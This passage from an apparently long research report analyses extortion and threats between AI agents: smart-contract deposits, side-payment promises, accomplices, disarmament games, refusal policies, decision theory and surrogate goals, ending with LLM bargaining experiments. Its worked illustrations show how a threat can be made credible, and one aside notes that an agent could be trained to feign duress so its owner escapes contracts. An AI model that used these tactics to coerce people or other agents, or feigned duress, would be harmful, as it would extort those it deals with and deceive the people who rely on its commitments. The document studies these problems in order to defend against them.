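Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, propose a different test, which would let victims cancel a commitment that resulted from an investment the threatener made solely to transfer wealth rather than create it. The threatener's deposit fits this description well, because its only purpose is to make the threat credible. Under a credibility test, the ransom contract would be enforceable precisely because the deposit achieved that purpose.

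### What an automated device would have to observe

To apply any of these tests, a device needs evidence from outside the contract, starting with evidence that there was a threat. A threat works only if the target knows about it, so the target can often pass on the evidence, unless the threatener can convince the target alone. A threat in a public smart contract is easiest to check. The device could read that the threatener loses 1.1 by leaving after a refusal and infer that the clause exists to make harm worthwhile.

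That inference requires knowing the payoffs, which the parties may misreport. Judging whether the target had a reasonable alternative requires outside information, such as whether another supplier has the same goods, which a program that can read only its own ledger can't get.

The device must also determine whether the threat was the reason for signing. This could be easier with AI agents than with people, since an investigator could run a copy of the target without the threat and see whether it still signs. But an owner who wants a way out of its contracts might train its agent to behave differently under threat.

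False claims of duress would undermine honest contracts too. Column could arrange for an associate to threaten it before it signs, wait for Row to cooperate, then defect and ask the device to cancel the fine. Column would get 1.5 and Row −0.5, as if they had never signed. The device could require complaints before anyone has to perform, but a target still under threat at that point may not dare to complain. A human arbitrator could judge each case individually, but the parties would have to trust the arbitrator, and many designers turned to automated devices to avoid needing that trust.

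## Devices limited to payments or to giving up options

A device that requires consent has to determine whom a contract affects and whether anyone signed under threat. Another approach lets each agent commit on its own but restricts what it can commit to. A designer could allow agents only to promise payments, or only to give up some of their own options. At first, neither kind of device seems to let an agent threaten harm if a demand is refused.

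### Steering a game by promising money

Promises to pay are common in human economies, where companies commit to wages and bonuses. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) suggest that it may be good for artificial agents to be able to make such promises too, because these promises often make cooperation an equilibrium.

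Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, asked how much an outsider can achieve just by promising players non-negative payments that depend on the outcome. The players trust the outsider to pay, but it can't change the rules of the game, forbid actions or fine anybody. The only assumption about how the players choose is that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

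In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A provider works at half speed if both use it. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 13 (was 3), 3 | 6, 4 |
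| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 (was 2) |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one. They choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a *k*-implementation, where *k* is the most the outsider will have to pay. They prove that the lowest price of an outcome *z* is

*k*(*z*) = Σ max [*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*z*)],

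which adds up what each player *i* could gain by switching to its best alternative *x*ᵢ while the others stick to their parts of *z*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would gain 0.5 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so an outsider can buy cooperation for 1. The price is zero exactly when *z* is already a Nash equilibrium.

An outsider can use this power to prevent extortion or to cause it. The peaceful and extorted outcomes of the ransom game are both Nash equilibria, and the outsider can bring about either one without paying. If the outsider promises the threatener 1.1 for doing harm after a refusal, the target pays the ransom, so the outsider never owes the 1.1.

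### When the players make the promises

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2002), a draft of their 2005 article, Jackson and Wilkie let the players make the promises themselves. Before playing the game, all players announce at the same time what they will pay each other in each possible outcome. These promises are public and binding. Many economists would expect an efficient result, since anyone who gains from another's action can offer to pay for it.

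One of their examples is a choice about contributing to a shared project:

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Row doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, both can contribute and neither gains by stopping. But Row can do better by promising Column just over 1 for every contribution either of them makes. Because this includes Row's own contributions, Row then has a reason not to contribute, while Column still gains slightly by contributing. Row ends up with almost 3 and Column with almost nothing, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

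Jackson and Wilkie trace the problem to each player's "solo payoff", the amount it could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players, neither will accept less than this, because each can cancel the other's promises by promising the same money back and then add its own promises. Here both solo payoffs are 3, but no outcome gives the players more than 4 in total. No pair of promises is therefore stable, and in equilibrium the players choose their promises at random.

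The result depends on the exact payoffs. Another of their examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report, with the payoffs scaled. Each player's solo payoff is 1, so (1, 1) satisfies both. To support it, each player can promise to pay the other 0.5 if it defects while the other cooperates. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium, since either player could get 1 instead of 0 by paying the other to cooperate. This is an improvement on program games, where mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

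*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) has a similarly encouraging result for agents that learn as they play. If the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium that the agents aren't reaching, at least one of them can gain by paying others until they reach it. But this doesn't protect against ransoms, since the total payoff is 10 whether or not the target pays.

Side payments can also help players at the expense of outsiders. Jackson and Wilkie show that two firms competing on price can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit should it undercut that rival. The firms can't collude this way when they compete on quantity.

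### An illustration: a threat built from a promise

Jackson and Wilkie point out that a player who promises to pay if it takes a certain action is in effect "posting a bond" against taking it. Geffner and colleagues give an example using a lopsided version of Chicken. If Row swerves and Column goes straight, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row gets 2 and Column gets 0. If they crash, each gets −10. Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. Row would now rather crash than swerve, so Column swerves. Row gets 2 and pays nothing. The promise looks generous, but it reduces the total payoff from 3 to 2.

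The same trick works in the ransom game. This is an illustration, not a case from the published papers. The threatener promises to pay the target 2 if the target refuses and the threatener leaves it unharmed:

| Target | Threatener | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Leaves | −2 (was 0) | 12 (was 10) |
| Pays | Leaves | 4 | 6 |
| Refuses | Harms | −1 | 2 |
| Pays | Harms | 3 | −2 |

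If the target refuses, the threatener now does better by doing harm (−1) than by leaving (−2). The target foresees this and pays 4, so the threatener never owes the 2. Any amount above 1 is enough, as with the threatener's deposit.

Jackson and Wilkie stress that players in their model can only offer rewards and can't threaten violence. The illustration shows that this restriction doesn't prevent threats if harming the other player is already a move in the game. The threatener's promise also has the same form as the one that supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Row agrees to pay Column if Row defects against a cooperator. In both cases, an agent rules out an action by promising to pay if it takes that action.

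### Limits that would stop it

A simple remedy is to let people waive payments. After refusing the demand, the target could waive the 2. The threatener would then prefer to leave and the target would keep its 10, so the target can safely refuse. A right to waive does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Column has no reason to release Row from a penalty for cheating it. But the target must be able to waive before the threatener acts, and the money must be owed to the target. If the threatener promises to destroy the money instead, the target has nothing to waive, and the promise works just like a deposit in a smart contract.

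Contract law may provide a safeguard. Jackson and Wilkie note that courts might not enforce a promise that depends only on what the promiser does, because the other party has given nothing in return. They add that people can easily avoid this limit by making the promise depend slightly on the other party's behaviour.

A stricter rule would let payments depend only on what the recipient does, as in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012). The threatener could then reward the target for refusing or for paying, but neither reward would give the threatener a reason to do harm. Row and Column could still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by each promising the other just over 0.5 for cooperating. The rule therefore allows the useful promise but blocks the threat, at least when only two parties are involved.

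In a scheme proposed by Geffner and colleagues, players add promises in small steps, each below a fixed cap, until someone objects. They then play the game with the promises made so far. Geffner and colleagues prove that if a game has an equilibrium that meets certain technical conditions, this scheme can support any outcome that maximizes the total payoff and makes every player better off than in that equilibrium. If someone departs from the plan, the others can end the process and return to the original equilibrium, because a single capped step is too small to destroy it.

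With a cap of 0.5, a threatener that had made its first promise would still rather leave after a refusal (−0.5) than do harm (−1). The target could then stop the process and refuse the ransom. But the cap has to be lower than what the threatener would lose by doing harm. If it would lose only 0.1, a single step would make the threat credible.

### Paying someone else to do the harm

A third party can defeat both the right to waive and the rule about recipients. Suppose the threatener promises to pay an accomplice 1.1 for harming the target if the target refuses, and doing so costs the accomplice 1. The accomplice doesn't want to waive its fee, and it earns the fee by its own action.

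The target could outbid the threatener by offering the accomplice 0.2 not to do the harm, which is much less than the ransom of 4. But the threatener can raise the accomplice's fee, and this costs it nothing if the target gives in. At a fee of 5, the accomplice gains 4 by doing the harm, so outbidding the threatener would cost the target at least as much as the ransom. The higher fee does make the threat riskier, because the threatener loses 5 instead of 1 if the target refuses. To profit, the threatener needs the target to pay more than five times in nine, up from one time in five.

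Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives the promise stage, even if the third is a bystander with no moves in the game. This works because a player can promise a large sum to each of the others if it takes a certain action, and anyone who wants to undo this commitment must cover what the player owes to everybody. With two players, cancelling a promise costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie see the result mainly as good news because it makes efficient outcomes easier to support. But the theorem also covers bad equilibria, so adding a bystander to the Prisoner's Dilemma makes mutual defection sustainable again.

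Willing third parties may not be hard to find. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies outsiders who offer players contracts with payments that depend on the outcome, and finds that the outsiders can extract profits from the players.

The designer could tighten the rule further by letting each payment depend only on the recipient's own action. This would block the threat, because the accomplice's fee has to depend on the target's refusal as well as on the harm. If the accomplice earned the fee for doing harm in any case, it would harm the target even after the target paid, and the target would have no reason to pay. The tighter rule would also block many ordinary contracts, such as one that pays a technician to replace a server only if a customer reports a fault. The device could forbid fees for harm instead, but it would then have to recognise harm, and the same instruction to shut down a server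 can be sabotage or maintenance.

### Disarmament games

A device that only lets agents give up actions needs no payments. In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), two players take turns permanently giving up some of their actions. When one player declines to give up any more, both play the game with the actions that remain. The model takes its name from arms control, where a country that disarms too quickly leaves itself open to attack, but it could also describe two companies giving up the right to sue each other over patents.

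Deng and Conitzer illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has a third action, called Painful:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Without disarmament, both players defect and each gets 1. Suppose Row gives up defecting. If Column still defects, Row will respond with Painful, and each will get 0.5. Column can do better by giving up defecting too, because cooperation is then the best action for both and each gets 3. It makes sense for Row to disarm first because it can still hurt Column.

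In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Row has no such protection. If it gives up defecting, Column will defect against it, so neither player disarms. Deng and Conitzer solve this by letting players gradually lower the maximum probability with which they will defect. After each step, disarmament may end at random and the players then play the game, so neither knows that it is taking the last step. Their game has the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, apart from scale. By their formula, if each step halves a player's maximum probability of defecting, both will continue as long as the chance of stopping after a step is at most one third.

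Deng and Conitzer prove that when players can give up only whole actions, it is NP-complete to decide whether disarmament can reach a given outcome, even in three rounds, which means that no efficient general method is known. When players can also limit the probability of playing an action, they can reach payoffs at least as good as any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. This is another folk theorem, and Deng and Conitzer provide an efficient way to find approximate solutions. In *Disarmament Games With Resource* (2018), they prove a similar result for players who give up resources, such as weapons or money, a fraction at a time.

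The folk theorem requires only a Nash equilibrium, so players may stay on the agreed path because they fear punishments that nobody would want to carry out. Selten's subgame perfection would rule out such punishments. As with program games, the theorem's conditions don't exclude the extorted outcome of the ransom game.

Others can check afterwards whether an agent kept a commitment to give up an action or make a payment, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, which uses disarmament to construct safe Pareto improvements. Courts can then enforce the commitment, or the agent's reputation can suffer if it cheats. A limit on a probability is harder to check, since a single move reveals little about it. Deng and Conitzer suggest treating the probability as a share of resources, so that an agent might agree to spend at most a tenth of its budget on a hostile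 project.

### An illustration: giving up "leave" and giving up "swerve"

In the ransom game and Chicken, the outcome depends heavily on whether agents can attach conditions to what they give up. These examples are again illustrations and not part of Deng and Conitzer's theorems.

Suppose first that the device allows no conditions. A threatener that gives up the option to leave will do harm whatever the target does, so the target has no reason to pay and the threatener gets −1 instead of 0. The target can still protect itself by giving up the option to pay, which needs no condition and makes any later threat pointless. However, Row can no longer make its promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except through gradual limits on probabilities.

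If the device does allow conditions, Row can give up the option of defecting when Column cooperates, and both get 1. But the threatener can also give up the option of leaving when the target refuses, which is the original threat and leads to (4, 6). Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach call such commitments "cuts" in their model of smart contracts.

In Chicken, an agent can secure the outcome it prefers with an unconditional commitment. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gives up the option to swerve. By the earlier test, this commitment is a threat, because it makes the driver act against its own interest only if the other driver refuses to give way. If the drivers take turns, as in Deng and Conitzer's model, they can't both throw out the wheel at once, but whoever goes first has the advantage.

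The two games differ in what the threatening agent wants to do after the other has given in. In Chicken, going straight punishes a driver who refuses to swerve and takes advantage of one who swerves, so the same action suits both cases. In the ransom game, harming a target that has paid lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and removes the target's reason to pay. Forbidding conditions therefore blocks only threats that require the agent to act differently depending on whether the other gives in.

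Even that protection depends on what the device counts as an action. An AI agent that acts through programs could delete every program except one that does harm if the other party refuses a demand. Each deletion is unconditional, but the agent ends up bound to a conditional threat. To prevent this, the device would have to let agents give up only concrete abilities, such as access to a server, and not plans.

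## Policies of refusing threats

Restrictions on commitment devices protect a target only if the threatener can't find an unrestricted device or hire an accomplice. The target can also protect itself by adopting a policy of never paying and making sure threateners know it. Schelling favoured this defence. In the ransom game, a threatener facing such a target would lose 1 by carrying out its threat, so it does better not to make one.

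A policy of refusing threats has no conditions and binds only the target, so a very simple commitment device can support it. The target still needs some device, because once a threatener has committed to carrying out its threat, the target does better to give in. An attacker therefore has little reason to believe a company that merely announces that it never pays ransoms.

Targets that refuse also protect each other. A threatener that can't tell which targets will refuse profits only if more than one in five pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to extort. Each target would therefore like the rest to refuse, while keeping the option of quietly paying if threatened itself.

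Refusal may fail to deter a threatener that gains something by carrying out its threats. A reputation for ruthlessness can win respect and make later threats more credible, although *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively expects the effects on reputation to hurt the threatener in most cases. In the ransom game, a reputation worth 0.5 would halve the cost of doing harm, and the threatener would then gain on average if more than one target in nine gave in. If the reputation were worth more than 1, the threatener would gain from the harm itself, and no policy of refusal could prevent it.

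### Giving in just rarely enough

A target that always refuses will suffer the threatened harm if the threatener has already committed to carrying it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety and decision theory, has suggested a softer rule, under which the target sometimes gives in, but not often enough to make the demand worthwhile for the threatener. *Ultimatum game* explains this rule with the experiment of that name, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

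Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, and would have done better to ask for $5. For any larger demand *d*, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/*d*:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just below | Proposer expects just below | Responder expects about |
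|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.56 |

The responder shaves off a little more for larger demands, so that the proposer always expects less by asking for more.

People in experiments behave somewhat like this. They almost always accept $5 and reject lower offers more often as the amount falls, though they punish low offers more harshly than the rule requires. They are also far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter prevented the proposer from offering more. This suggests they reject low offers partly to discourage them, not just because they dislike unequal splits.

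In the ransom game, the fair payment is zero, and the threatener breaks even when the target pays one time in five. If the target pays slightly less often than that, the threatener can expect a small loss from making the threat. If the threatener makes it anyway, the target gets a payoff of almost 2.8 on average, compared with 2 under strict refusal.

More generally, if the ransom is *r* and doing harm costs the threatener *c*, the limit is *c*/(*r* + *c*). If harm costs the threatener only 0.1, the target can pay a ransom of 4 only one time in 41, which is almost the same as never paying. The softer rule helps much more when the threatener has a lot to lose. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies it to a version of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and Samin treats 2 each as fair.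 A driver can then swerve for a committed opponent 97% of the time and still leave that opponent with less than 2 on average.

For the rule to work, the target must know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about this to refuse. The threatener must also be unable to predict the random draw, or it will threaten only when the target is going to give in.

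Repeated demands are a further difficulty. If the target in the ransom game treats each demand as new and pays one time in five, a threatener that asks five times before doing harm will get its money 67% of the time. The one-fifth limit therefore has to cover the whole episode. Readers of Samin's post pointed out that such a limit is awkward in ordinary bargaining, where the other side may have a legitimate reason to come back with a better offer. The responder can't always tell such an offer from a tactic.

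### Refusing without a device

Some researchers think that a sufficiently rational target would refuse even if it had no commitment device. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what its available actions would cause. Once the threatener has made its threat, paying leads to 6 and refusing to 2, so the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should instead ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer or another. If a threatener has predicted the target by working through the same procedure, its prediction depends on that answer too. In simplified notation, the two theories tell an agent that observes *x* to choose the action *a* that maximises

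- causal: E[*V* | do(action = *a*), observation = *x*]
- functional: E[*V* | do(output of the procedure for *x* = *a*)]

where *V* is the payoff and "do" means setting something to a chosen value and tracing everything that depends on it.

Suppose the threatener in the ransom game binds itself only if it predicts that the target will pay, and its predictions are right 90% of the time. A target whose procedure is to pay faces a threat 90% of the time and gets an average payoff of 6.4, while one whose procedure is to refuse faces a threat 10% of the time and averages 9.2. Refusing is the better procedure as long as the predictions are right more than two thirds of the time.

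*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as choosing between the policies "always pay" and "never pay" without regard to the agent's observations. Decision theories that work this way are called updateless, because the agent selects its policy before considering what it has observed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, finds the advice absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer and is certain never to face such a situation again. Schwarz argues that this person should obviously pay, because avoiding the blackmail is no longer an option. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also points out that an agent can get the same protection by caring about different things. In the ransom game, a target that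 would lose more than 4 in pride by paying will refuse under causal decision theory too.

Much of this dispute disappears if the target can choose its policy in advance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts functional decision theory as one very general precommitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who makes this commitment refuses blackmail and keeps promises, such as a promise to pay $1,000 to a driver who rescues people from the desert only if they will pay. A disposition that makes promises credible and threats unprofitable sounds like exactly what differential progress calls for.

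But a threatener, too, can be disposed to act as it would have committed to act. If committing to harm a target that refuses would have been a good bet, such a threatener will carry out the harm even without a deposit or contract. The theory may make both sides more resolute, and it doesn't by itself determine which side adapts to the other.

### Threateners that commit without looking

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that sound decision theory doesn't remove the problem. A policy of refusing threats works if the threatener chooses its policy in response. But the target deliberately doesn't respond to the threatener's policy, because a target that adapts is easy to exploit, and the threatener may ignore the target's policy for the same reason. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are then back in a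 game of Chicken, and each chooses based on what it expected of the other beforehand.

Defenders of refusal reply that committing to a threat against a target that refuses threats is irrational. Samin says that a target should respond to a stone with "Threat" written on it as it would to any other threatener, so that nobody gains by turning into a stone. DiGiovanni argues that this misses the difference between a choice that turns out badly and one that was bad given what the agent knew. A threatener that thought half of all targets would give in had good reason to commit to its threat, even if it then met a target that never gives in.

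Samin's advice also raises the question of how to treat real stones. Swerving to avoid a boulder in the road doesn't make future boulders more likely. But if targets give way to things that can't respond to them, threateners will want to appear unable to respond, or to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate. Samin would have the target consider why the obstacle is there, and give way to natural boulders but not to obstacles that someone created to influence it. This distinction is sensible, but it requires the target to know how the obstacle came about, which threateners have good reason to hide.

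Another reply is that agents have no need to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that the important deadline is when an agent reads and verifies the others' commitments, and that it can think for as long as it likes before then. This would reduce the number of foolish commitments, but it would not stop two careful agents from choosing policies that clash. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, sees such clashes as a particular danger for updateless agents that start from different beliefs. Soto also doubts the general argument that superintelligent systems would surely be clever enough to coordinate. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the arguments from decision theory are overconfident.

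How much this matters depends on how many threateners commit blindly and how much harm they can do. Suppose a fraction *f* of threateners commit whatever the target's policy is, and the rest threaten only targets that pay. A target that always pays gets 6, while one that never pays gets 10 − 8*f* on average, so refusal is better if fewer than half of threateners commit blindly. If the harm were 800 instead of 8, refusal would be better only if fewer than one in 200 did.

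The softer rule doesn't solve this, because its limit depends on the threatener's payoffs, not the target's. A target facing a harm of 800 would still have to refuse more than four times in five. Refusal makes threats rarer, but when someone carries one out, the target suffers the full harm. This is the main reason to redirect threats towards something harmless instead of only refusing them.

### What counts as fair

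To use the softer rule, an agent needs a fair outcome to measure demands against. Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), assumed the agent had one. It proposed that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. In its example, one agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. They can settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each considers this unfair, but neither has gained from its view of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised the idea, giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

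Agents that honestly disagree about what is fair can therefore still reach deals, but some of their negotiations will fail. If the proposer in the ultimatum game sincerely believes that it deserves $6, one negotiation in six fails, and if it believes that it deserves $9, almost half do. One of Samin's readers worried that in real disputes, which involve many issues at once, the losses could approach those of never giving in. The agents could move their standards closer together after each failure, but an agent known to do this gives others a reason to overstate what they consider fair.

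Many well-known standards of fairness also reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* examines one of them, the CoCo value, which depends partly on a contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. In the ransom game, the target's best move in this contest is to refuse, and the threatener's is then to do harm. This leaves the threatener with −1 and the target with 2, a difference of −3. The CoCo value splits the largest possible total equally and adjusts for this difference, so the threatener gets (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5, the same ransom as in Nash's model.

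A target that used the CoCo value as its standard would pay 3.5 without objection. If the threatener demanded 4, the target would only need to keep the threatener's expected gain below 3.5, so it could pay almost nine times in ten. The softer rule resists extortion only if the fairness standard ignores what each side could gain by threatening the other. *Ultimatum game* concedes that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of decision-making, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will adopt the same standard, let alone one that ignores gains from threats.

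### Using refusal to coerce

An agent that can credibly refuse bad terms can also refuse reasonable ones. Suppose a causal decision theorist makes the offer in an ultimatum game and can predict that an updateless responder will reject anything less than $9. The proposer keeps $1 by offering $9 and gets nothing by offering less, so it offers $9. *Ultimatum game* presents rejecting lower offers as what an updateless responder would in fact do.

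A responder that holds out for $9 is only making a bare demand, like Schelling's buyer, but the outcome is about as lopsided as if it had made a successful threat. Agents that believe they are only standing up for themselves may also be slow to notice that their demands have become excessive.

The softer rule limits this use of refusal if the other side follows it too. A proposer that considers $5 fair can offer $9 to such a responder slightly less than five times in nine and otherwise offer less, so the responder averages just under $5. The responder gains nothing by holding out, but the two fail to agree almost half the time.

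Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2013 post objected that destroying value to punish an unfair demand is itself blackmail. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a gentler method in which each player receives what the *other* player considers its fair share. If A thinks that A should get 6 and B should get 4, while B thinks they should get 5 each, A gets 5 and B gets 4. Under the softer rule, B would average only 3.33. But if A claimed that 9 was fair, A would still get 5 and B would get 1. A neither gains nor loses by exaggerating under Armstrong's method, so it could hurt B without hurting itself. One reader concluded that some punishment is useful until agents can trust each other's reasoning.

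In the ransom game, by contrast, the target can't use a policy of never paying to coerce the threatener. The target can do no better than keep the 10 it already has, and its refusal takes nothing from a threatener that leaves it alone. A policy of refusal is safest when it covers only demands backed by threats of harm and leaves the division of gains from trade to another rule.

### Extortion and enforcement

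A policy of refusing every demand backed by harm would be too broad, because laws and contracts also rely on such demands. Some of these demands are not threats in the relevant sense, since whoever makes them would carry out the harm even if it influenced nobody. A bank repossesses a house after missed payments to recover its money, and a landlord evicts a tenant to let the flat to someone who pays. A borrower who refuses to give in will therefore lose the house.

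Punishment is harder to classify, since prisons and inspections cost the state money. Suppose a factory dumps waste in a river. Stopping would lower the factory's payoff by 4 and raise the town's by 4. The town commits to a penalty that, if imposed, would lower the factory's payoff by 8 and the town's by 1. These payoffs are the same as in the ransom game, so an agent that identified threats by payoffs alone would have to defy the town as well as the criminal.

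Samin accepts part of this conclusion. In Samin's view, it makes sense to jail people to stop them from committing more crimes, or to refuse to trade with them, but a punishment that exists only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. One reader replied that a state still has good reason to carry out such punishments as a warning to others, and that a smarter population should be able to make useful punishments work at least as well as people do now.

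An agent can use policy reasoning to decide which demands to refuse, by asking whether, before knowing which side it would be on, it would have wanted such demands to succeed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column benefits from being subject to a fine for defecting, because Row won't cooperate without the fine. A factory owner who also drinks from the river might accept penalties for dumping for the same reason. But few people would choose in advance to live in a world where ransom demands succeed.

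An agent could refuse threats in general but submit to penalties that it has freely agreed to or that a legitimate authority imposes. These exceptions would give threateners a reason to pass off their demands as enforcement, for example by inventing a debt, and would bring back the problem of baselines, because the agent would have to decide which authorities are legitimate and which agreements it made freely.

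## Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to make threats harmless when a policy of refusal fails to deter them. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, so that threateners have something else to threaten. The principal picks something it doesn't care about, such as whether other people burn their own money. The agent then takes a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 harming the principal. Someone who would have said "pay, or I'll spend $100 on advertisements attacking your business" can now say "pay, or I'll burn $100" and expect the same response. If the agent refuses and the threatener burns the money, the principal loses nothing.

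Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter exists. She now pursues *U* + *V*, where *U* is her original goals and *V* is her concern about the sphere. Bob, who wants her money, can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

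Baumann says this solves only part of the problem. Carrying out a threat becomes harmless, but threats can still succeed. Alice may hand over her money because the sphere now horrifies her, and Bob may use the money to become more powerful.

In the ransom game, the threatener loses 1 by doing harm, so the matching surrogate threat is to burn 1 unit of its own money:

| What happens | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
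|---|---|---|
| The target pays | 4 | 6 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does harm | −1 | 2 |
| The target refuses and the threatener burns money | −1 | 10 |

If the target refuses a quarter of the time, whichever threat it faces, the threatener expects 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.75 either way. The target expects 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 when the threat is to do harm, and 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 when it is to burn money. Even in the second case, the target is 3 worse off than if nobody had threatened it.

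A surrogate goal takes nothing from the threatener, so unlike a policy of refusal, it gives the threatener no reason to resist. The principal also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is, whereas offering threateners a fixed sum to leave it alone would require estimating what they could otherwise extort.

### Choosing the goal

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent from its real work. An agent that hated all burning of money, for example, might campaign against artists who burn banknotes. Alice can avoid this by choosing something that almost never happens by itself, like the making of her sphere. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she minds only spheres that people make to extort her. But then she has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult and which again raises the problem of baselines.

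The surrogate goal must also be separate from what the principal really values. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both goals. Even when the goals are unrelated, Bob might threaten to kill her and make the sphere, because he wants the largest possible threat. To avoid this, Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If Alice minds larger spheres more, Bob can strengthen his threat by proposing a bigger sphere, without also threatening her life.

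Alice's relatives also want her to live. A death threat therefore puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere affects only Alice, so Bob may prefer the death threat. Her relatives could adopt the same surrogate goal, but people who share only some of her concerns might then lose money to threats that would otherwise not have involved them. Ideally, people with similar goals would adopt similar surrogates, but Baumann sees no obvious way for them to coordinate.

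The surrogate goal also has to last. Yudkowsky rejected his own version because the modified agent would have reasons to modify itself again. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she could protect herself by adopting another surrogate goal or by getting rid of this one. Baumann replies that she can commit to keeping it, for example by making its preservation a goal in itself. An updateless agent wouldn't need such a commitment, since it would follow whichever policy served its original goals best, even if that policy was to take threats about spheres seriously.

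An agent may not need to change its values. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a policy called concession equivalence. Suppose a harmless threat and a harmful one are equally credible and make the same demand, but carrying out the harmful one would be α times as bad for the threatener. An agent with this policy is equally likely to give in to either. When α is just above 1, a threatener slightly prefers the harmless threat.

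### Experiments with language models

In January 2024, Forethought's *Project Ideas*, a list of research suggestions about advanced AI, called for experiments on surrogate goals in language models. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer reported what they believe are the first such experiments.

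GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which people then checked twice and usually corrected. In one of them, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario has three versions. In the default threat, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of its own money. In the pointless threat, the threatener will spend the money on something that neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The model must choose whether to give in. It should respond to the surrogate threat as it originally responded to the default threat, and keep ignoring the pointless one.

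The models' ordinary behaviour made this hard to test. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, perhaps because a strange threat in a story usually matters to somebody. The team therefore told the models to ignore threats that do no harm and to give in to highly effective ones.

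They then tried four ways of adding the surrogate goal.

- **Simple prompt.** The model read an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user, and some labelled examples.
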